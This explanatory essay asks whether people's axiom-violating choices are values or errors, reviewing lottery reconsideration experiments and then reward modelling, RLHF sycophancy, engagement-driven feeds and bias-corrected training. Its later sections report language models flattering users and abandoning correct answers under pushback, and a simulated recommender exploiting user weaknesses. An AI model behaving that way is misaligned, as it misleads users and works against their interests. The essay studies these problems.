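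In the online study, better reasoners did not move towards independence more often, though we might expect them to if the axiom were plainly correct. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people a set of puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Among people who scored below average, 36% changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom and 17% dropped the axiom, compared with 27% and 30% of those who scored above average. People who changed their lottery choices also made their first click sooner, after 28 seconds rather than 41. They may have felt strongly about the axiom, or they may have deferred to it without much thought. One participant reported switching exactly those choices that had been hardest to make, which suggests that some people use a rule to decide between options they find about equally good.

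### Second thoughts about retirement

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried to explain the axioms more simply, breaking the independence axiom into six parts that people could grasp one at a time. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments that would determine how much they could spend each year after age 65.

One principle of consistent choice is that only the final probabilities matter. For example, a 50% chance of entering a draw that pays out half the time is as good as a 25% chance of the same prize. Students chose between a safer and a riskier investment twice, once with the chances shown in stages and once with the final probabilities worked out. Of the 237 students who returned for another session two to four weeks later, 26.1% had at first chosen differently in the two versions. The researchers showed students their inconsistent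 answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both versions. Students could then change either answer, both or neither.

Among the 237 students who took part twice, inconsistencies between versions fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of possible cases, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The students' answers also became much less noisy, but Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in their average caution. Reconsidering seems to have removed random errors but not the dislike of risk.

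Students may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers wanted them to. To test this, Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. Students revised only 1.9% of those, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent ones, so they did not change answers merely because someone asked. They may still have felt pressure to revise the inconsistent pairs, because people who see two of their answers conflict may assume that one must be wrong.

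The best evidence against this is the one axiom on which inconsistencies did not decline in either session, even though the students faced the same screens and pressure as before. Benjamin and colleagues call it "Irrelevance of Background Counterfactuals", and it requires people to ignore what might have happened but did not. In an earlier abstract, they describe the exception as related to regret. Many people defend their answers to Allais's gambles on similar grounds. If we judge values by what people keep after a second look, caring about what might have been has a better claim to be a value than the other inconsistencies in the study.

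### Giving people a reason to refuse

Critics have objected that Nielsen and Rehbeck made the axioms look too good. Almost any sensible rule is attractive next to absurd controls, and nothing on the screen gave subjects a reason to break one. Also, only people who had accepted an axiom could revise their violations of it, so the results leave out those who disliked the axiom from the start.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the experiment to meet these objections. They left out the controls, called the rules "choice assistants" and let all subjects review all their choices, whether or not any conflicted. They also displayed the lotteries so that subjects could see what they would miss by choosing one over the other.

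| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 also gives a 42% chance of €9, while lottery 2 gives only a 38% chance, so lottery 1 dominates. But if the outcome in the last column comes up, someone who chose lottery 1 gets nothing and knows that lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who hates regret might prefer lottery 2.

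The main experiment had 237 subjects in Bonn and tested four axioms. Acceptance varied far more than in Ohio. It was 83% for dominance, 68% for transitivity, 54% for consistency and 40% for branch independence. (Consistency here meant treating two lotteries with the same probabilities alike, however their outcomes line up with those of a third.)

Herweg and colleagues count a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the subject ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the subject ended up not accepting the axiom and still breaking it. About a quarter of all cases fit one of these descriptions. Roughly 70% of those were intentional and 30% were mistakes. The intentional share was 45% for dominance, 73% for transitivity, 75% for consistency and 91% for branch independence.

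These definitions treat inaction as a decision. Someone who declined a rule at the start, broke it without noticing and then clicked through the last stage would count as an intentional violator, but subjects had to change a lottery choice to count as having made a mistake. In about 70% of the intentional cases, the subject had not accepted the axiom initially. These subjects may have disagreed with it or just preferred to choose for themselves. When Herweg and colleagues left out everyone who had initially declined the axiom, the intentional shares fell to 13%, 43%, 45% and 63%. The split between mistakes and intentional violations therefore depends heavily on how researchers classify people who decline a rule and then do nothing.

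When another 112 subjects saw the same lotteries as plain lists, with the amounts in increasing order, none of them violated dominance. The lists hide the occasions for regret, but they also make the better lottery easy to spot, so this result does not show whether the earlier subjects had feared regret or failed to compare the lotteries properly. For the other three axioms, between 71% and 87% of the clear cases were still intentional. Regret is probably not the main reason people keep those violations, since they also kept them when the lists hid the occasions for it.

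In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against the answers they had just given to problems such as Allais's, and few changed their minds. That study had only 29 subjects and used hypothetical choices. Humphrey and Kruse repeated it on a larger scale in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (2024) and a follow-up in 2025. As Bayle and colleagues report, violations of independence persisted even after subjects had read Savage's arguments for the axiom.

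This seems to contradict the Cornell study, in which students became more consistent with nearly every part of the same axiom. The results may be compatible if people accept most of the parts that lead to the independence axiom but reject the one that requires ignoring what might have been. Someone who rejects one part can reasonably reject the axiom. To test this, researchers could show the six parts to people who have rejected Savage's arguments and ask which they reject.

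### Three methods that disagree

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compare three ways to look for mistaken choices besides reconsideration. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and aims, but perfect skill at pursuing those aims, would choose differently. An improvable choice need not be a mistake because, as on the second view, thinking harder takes effort that may not be worthwhile.

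The study examines two habits. The first is caution about small stakes. Offered $14 for certain or a 50% chance of $30, many people take the $14, although the gamble is worth $15 on average. The second is the common ratio effect, which violates independence. When both chances are multiplied by 0.2, so that the choice is between a 20% chance of $14 and a 10% chance of $30, people become more willing to try for the $30. Both habits were strong in the main experiment, which had 999 subjects.

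| Method | Sign that a choice is improvable | What it implies about the two habits |
|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | The person misstates the chances or prizes | They are not due to misunderstanding |
| Asking about confidence | The person feels unsure of the choice | People who lack these habits are the ones in error |
| Matching patterns | The same pattern appears in a similar task where it is plainly wrong | The habits are errors |

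To check that subjects understood the lotteries, the researchers asked them to write down the chance and prize for every type of ticket. Those who did this correctly were more cautious, taking the certain amount 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who made errors.

Subjects took the safe option 78% of the time when they rated their confidence at 50 or more out of 100, but only 43% of the time when they rated it lower. If low confidence is a sign of error, the people who gambled were wrong.

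Bernheim and colleagues removed the risk to see whether the same patterns of choice would appear. Subjects chose between two bags of tickets. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but one bag's payment was written as a formula. For example, subjects might choose between $14 and $(0.5 × 30), where the formula is the better choice because it equals $15. The plain amount was better in half of these problems, but subjects chose it 64% of the time, and the common ratio effect also appeared. This suggests that caution about real lotteries may be a calculation error.

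Further experiments suggest that neither confidence nor pattern matching is reliable. The researchers asked 600 new subjects why they had not been fully confident. For half of the risky choices in question, a top-rated reason was that the option they had picked might turn out badly. Reasons that implied a flaw in the decision were top-rated for only 22%. Many subjects had apparently mistaken the bags without risk for lotteries, and the pattern was much weaker among people who understood that no risk was involved.

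Checking understanding is the safest of the three methods, but it also missed about a quarter of the wrong answers in the tasks without risk. Someone can copy the prizes correctly and still choose the smaller prize. Reconsideration might catch some of these errors, but the dominance results show that it misses others.

None of these methods can show that a person has the wrong aims. Bernheim and colleagues discuss the claim that people who consume sugary drinks care too little about their health. We could show that these people are misinformed about the risks, or forget the risks in the shop. But if someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no further fact would prove them wrong.

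### Beyond lotteries

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run the same test on love, revenge or disgust. Nielsen and Rehbeck think their method could work for many other rules, including rules for making choices as a group, but it needs two choices that conflict. A parent who always puts their own child first breaks no axiom of rational choice. Neither does someone who would give up a month's pay to see an enemy punished, as long as their other preferences are consistent with that. An experimenter would have no inconsistency to show either of them, even though people disagree about whether such motives are values or errors.

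Disgust would be easier to test. Someone might agree that a brand-new chamber pot is as clean as a soup bowl and that equally clean dishes are equally good to eat from, yet still refuse soup from the pot. If they kept refusing after seeing the conflict, we would not know whether they valued the refusal or could not overcome their disgust.

People also have little to lose by revising a choice between lotteries. The prizes in Ohio were at most $30, and few people feel strongly about a 20% chance of $7. Asking parents to stop favouring their children asks much more of them, so people's willingness to correct their lottery choices is weak evidence about whether they would give up that preference.

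A host could try the test on dinner guests. Before the party, the guests might accept the rule that whether they eat nuts should not depend on whether they can see the bowl. Later, the host could point out that they had turned down nuts at the door and then eaten half the bowl. The Ohio students reconsidered their lotteries in much the same state of mind as when they first chose, but the guests would be reconsidering with the bowl in front of them. A guest might sincerely agree that eating the nuts was a mistake and still eat more.

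## What happens when AI systems learn from biased human judgments?

The students in Ohio could revise their choices after seeing that they conflicted. People who rate answers for a language model don't get that chance in standard training, which treats all their judgments as equally reliable. If the raters share a bias, the model can learn it as though it were something people want.

### From comparisons to rewards

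A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, which gives every answer a number. The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If *r*_A and *r*_B are the rewards of two answers, then

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

This is the noisy-choice rule from the first view, with α set to 1 and only two options. Answers with equal rewards each win half the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula predicts the raters' picks as well as possible.

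The formula allows only for random mistakes. A rater may pick the worse answer, especially when the two are close in quality, but always less than half the time. Under this assumption, an answer that wins more than half of its comparisons must be better.

Suppose that flattering and plain answers are equally accurate, and that raters pick the flattering one 60% of the time. The formula then gives flattery a reward of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Collecting more ratings would make the 60% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't remove the reward for flattery.

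The next step in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is to train the language model to earn high rewards without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the ideal result, in which each answer's probability becomes proportional to its old probability times e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes for reward. For a model that used to flatter half the time, a reward of 0.4 has these effects.

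| Training pressure β | Odds of flattery | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

The model now flatters users habitually because raters slightly preferred flattery. It can also learn to put flattery ahead of accuracy. If raters pick the more accurate of two equally flattering answers only 55% of the time, accuracy adds 0.2 to an answer's score while flattery adds 0.4, so a false but flattering answer scores 0.2 higher than a true but plain one. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

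A bias in most comparisons does not always have this effect. Suppose an answer that agrees with the user's mistake beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but loses to a tenth, much clearer correction 99% of the time. The agreeing answer's reward minus a correction's reward is the logarithm of the odds that the agreeing answer wins, which is about 0.4 for each of the nine corrections and −4.6 for the tenth. These differences add up to less than zero, so the corrections receive a higher reward on average.

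Shapira and colleagues measured these gaps in public reward models, using factual questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers also drew several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

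People who ask factual questions presumably want the truth, so these results fit the first view's warning against treating biases as random noise.

### Do raters prefer flattery?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the bias in three collections of human comparisons by using an AI grader to score how much each answer agreed with the user.

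| Collection | Who judged | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap, in points | Gap for false moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the part of the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | −2.3 |

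In the remaining cases, the two answers were equally agreeable. The raters' preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest where the user was right, when preferring agreement is reasonable. A model might still learn from those cases that agreement is rewarded in general, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the data to test this.

When users made false claims about morals or relationships, raters in Chatbot Arena clearly favoured answers that agreed with them, while raters in Community Alignment slightly disfavoured such answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task matters, because someone voting on a public website may pick the answer they like, while an annotator in a study of diverse values may judge more carefully. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the rater's state can also shift these judgments, much as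 the time of day affected which snacks workers chose.

This dependence on context supports the third view. A defender of the first view could reply that people judge better under some conditions, but would then have to say which ones.

Sycophancy also has sources other than raters. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, some trained only to predict text and others trained further as assistants. The text predictors already leaned towards a wrong answer that someone had suggested in the question, and leaned further when that person was a professor rather than an unreliable stranger. Giving more weight to a professor is often sensible, so this part of the behaviour fits the second view better than the first.

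The text predictors mostly kept their answers when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The finished assistants gave up more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence. But in one family of models, this behaviour was most common after training on example conversations, and later training on preferences reduced it.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which preference training made a model more sycophantic without any human raters. Under pressure, the model, OLMo-3-7B, abandoned 12% of its correct answers before this training and 32% after it. AI models had written all the answers in the training data. In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model that was much less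 sycophantic. The researchers found no example of an assistant wrongly giving in in the training data. Yet when they reversed the labels on those pairs and trained the model again, the rate fell to 0.6%.

A developer therefore cannot conclude from a sycophantic model that its raters liked flattery. Replacing raters with written principles does not remove the risk of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness, and some of the rules rewarded answers that "validate their views". A small model trained on rules that stressed such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% under rules that stressed the opposite. The difference is small, and the researchers picked the 20 values most likely to produce a difference.

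### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies learn from behaviour on a much larger scale. Their ranking algorithms predict which posts a user will like, share, reply to or linger over, and show those first, much as a host might refill the bowl whenever a guest takes a nut.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared such a feed with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts without knowing which list each came from.

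The political posts picked by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the plain feed, by 0.75 standard deviations. They also showed more hostility towards political opponents and left readers feeling worse about the other side. Users liked the algorithm's picks slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but liked its political picks less (by 0.18).

The gap between what users clicked on and what they said they wanted supports the first view's claim that behaviour can misrepresent what people want, but it doesn't show that their answers are free of bias. When the researchers re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted, the new feed was less angry and less hostile, but it mainly left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 posts per user to choose from, so a larger pool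 might have given a different result. Still, someone has to decide whether a considered wish to see only one's opponents insulted is a value or an error.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American X users professed, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted tended to go against them (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, and a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans.

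Replies may be part of the reason. People sometimes reply to posts because they object to them, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the mistake would lie in assuming that people want more of whatever they respond to. The users themselves may have made no mistake, since arguing against a view they reject is consistent with their values.

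### Knowing a user's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, ask what a recommender would do if it knew more about its users. In their simulation, the recommender picks one of 1,000 videos each day and earns a point if the user watches to the end. Each video has five numbers for features that people value, such as genre and storyline, and five for tricks that keep them watching, such as cliffhangers. The user has ten matching numbers for their tastes and their weakness for each trick.

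Let *V* be the squared distance between the video and the user on the five tastes, and *B* the squared distance on the five tricks. The user finishes the video with probability e^(−*V*−*B*). Watching it is worth 10 − 100*V* to the user, where 0 is the value of doing something else. The tricks therefore affect whether the user finishes the video, but not its value to them.

| Video | *V* | *B* | Chance that the user finishes | Value to the user |
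|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the user's tastes | 0.05 | 0.60 | 52% | 5 |
| Uses tricks that work on the user | 0.15 | 0.10 | 78% | −5 |

A recommender that has both sets of numbers picks the second video. In the simulation, users finished 77% of the videos such a recommender picked but ended up worse off, at about −2.4 per video. With another recommender, designed to pick whatever the user values most, users finished only 46% of the videos but gained about 3 per video.

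Gorman and Armstrong also tried recommenders that started out knowing either the user's tastes or the user's biases, but not both. The one that knew only the tastes began with fairly suitable videos, because it had no other way to hold the user's attention, but it served the user less well as it learned from their viewing which tricks worked. The one that knew only the biases began with the most manipulative videos and improved as it learned the user's tastes. Knowing the biases was more harmful than knowing the tastes, though both recommenders were equally good at getting videos watched. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn values directly, rather than learn biases first and then deduce values from behaviour.

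This is awkward for the first view, whose methods work out what people want by modelling their biases. But the danger comes from combining that knowledge with the wrong goal, and a recommender designed to benefit the user could model the tricks' effects without using them. The simulation also relies on the first view's main assumption. Tastes and tricks affect viewing in the same way, and only the designers' decision makes one a value and the other a bias. A viewer who loves cliffhangers would disagree with the designers, and behaviour alone could not settle the matter, as Armstrong had already proved with Mindermann.

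### Giving less weight to biased judgments

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses knowledge of biases to correct what a model learns. The method multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by α, the number that measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Developers usually give α one fixed value, but here each judgment has its own. An AI judge estimates the probability *D* that a bias influenced the rater's choice, and then

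α = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(θ − *D*)))

The value of α falls as *D* rises. It is one half when *D* equals θ, and *k* sets how sharply it falls. With *k* = 5 and θ = 0.5, α is 0.18 for a choice that is 80% likely to be biased and 0.82 for one that is 20% likely to be biased.

In the paper's main example, a well-known puzzle, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cares deeply about discrimination. Most then judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

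Suppose three raters pick the wrong answer and one picks the right one. With α fixed at 1, the wrong answer's reward ends up higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. With the α values above, the three wrong picks pull on the reward with a total strength of 0.55 and the right pick with 0.82, so training favours the right answer. The judge assesses each rater's choice as well as the question, so the choice of a rater who avoids the trap still counts.

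The researchers tested the method on questions designed to trigger 29 biases, with simulated raters who picked the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with the method gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed α. When the raters picked the biased answer five times out of six, the model still scored 53.5%. The method also did better than a fixed α in a smaller test, but 21 questions were too few to show a clear improvement over the untrained model.

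These gains depend on how often the judge spots a bias. Compared with a fixed α, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for biases the judge spotted more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for those it spotted less than 55% of the time. The method also needs some raters to resist the bias. If all of them picked the wrong answer, lowering α would weaken the pull toward that answer but never reverse it.

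The results support the first view for questions whose answers people can check. They do not test the premise that true preferences lie beneath the expressed ones, because the researchers started with an answer key and made up the raters. The researchers also used labelled examples to calibrate the main judge and to choose *k* and θ. One of the biases in the smaller test is the sunk-cost fallacy. But someone who finishes a dull book because they have started it may care about finishing things, and a rater who prefers a kind answer to a blunt one may value kindness.

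The paper acknowledges the risk of paternalism but argues that the method reinterprets people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. But people do not always accept the standard of rationality behind such experiments. Some have kept choices that they knew violated the independence axiom.

### Work that raters cannot check

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, point out that developers rely on human judgment at every stage, from choosing training data to overseeing the finished system in use. Biased and context-sensitive judgment is one of five bottlenecks they identify. The others are contested values, limited attention, limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and a lack of expertise to check the work.

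Correcting for bias addresses only part of this list. Raters with too little attention need more time or better tools, which is consistent with the second view. Raters with different values can disagree without anyone being mistaken, so the third view's proposal of negotiated norms seems more suitable for them. When raters lack expertise, the relevant judgment under the fourth view is what they would say if they knew more, but developers cannot learn that by asking them.

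The last problem grows as AI systems take on harder work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers using AI systems for AI safety research, where many tasks have no clear test of success. On such tasks, human approval does not show that the work is correct, so training on approval may produce convincing mistakes. Voudouris and colleagues call the psychology of these judgments "strikingly under-examined", and AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists systematic human error in training as an unsolved problem.

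An AI judge could help with the Linda puzzle because the researchers knew the right answer and could measure how often the judge was wrong. For work beyond the raters' expertise, there may be no known right answer, and developers would then struggle to tell a judge that removes the raters' biases from one that adds its own.
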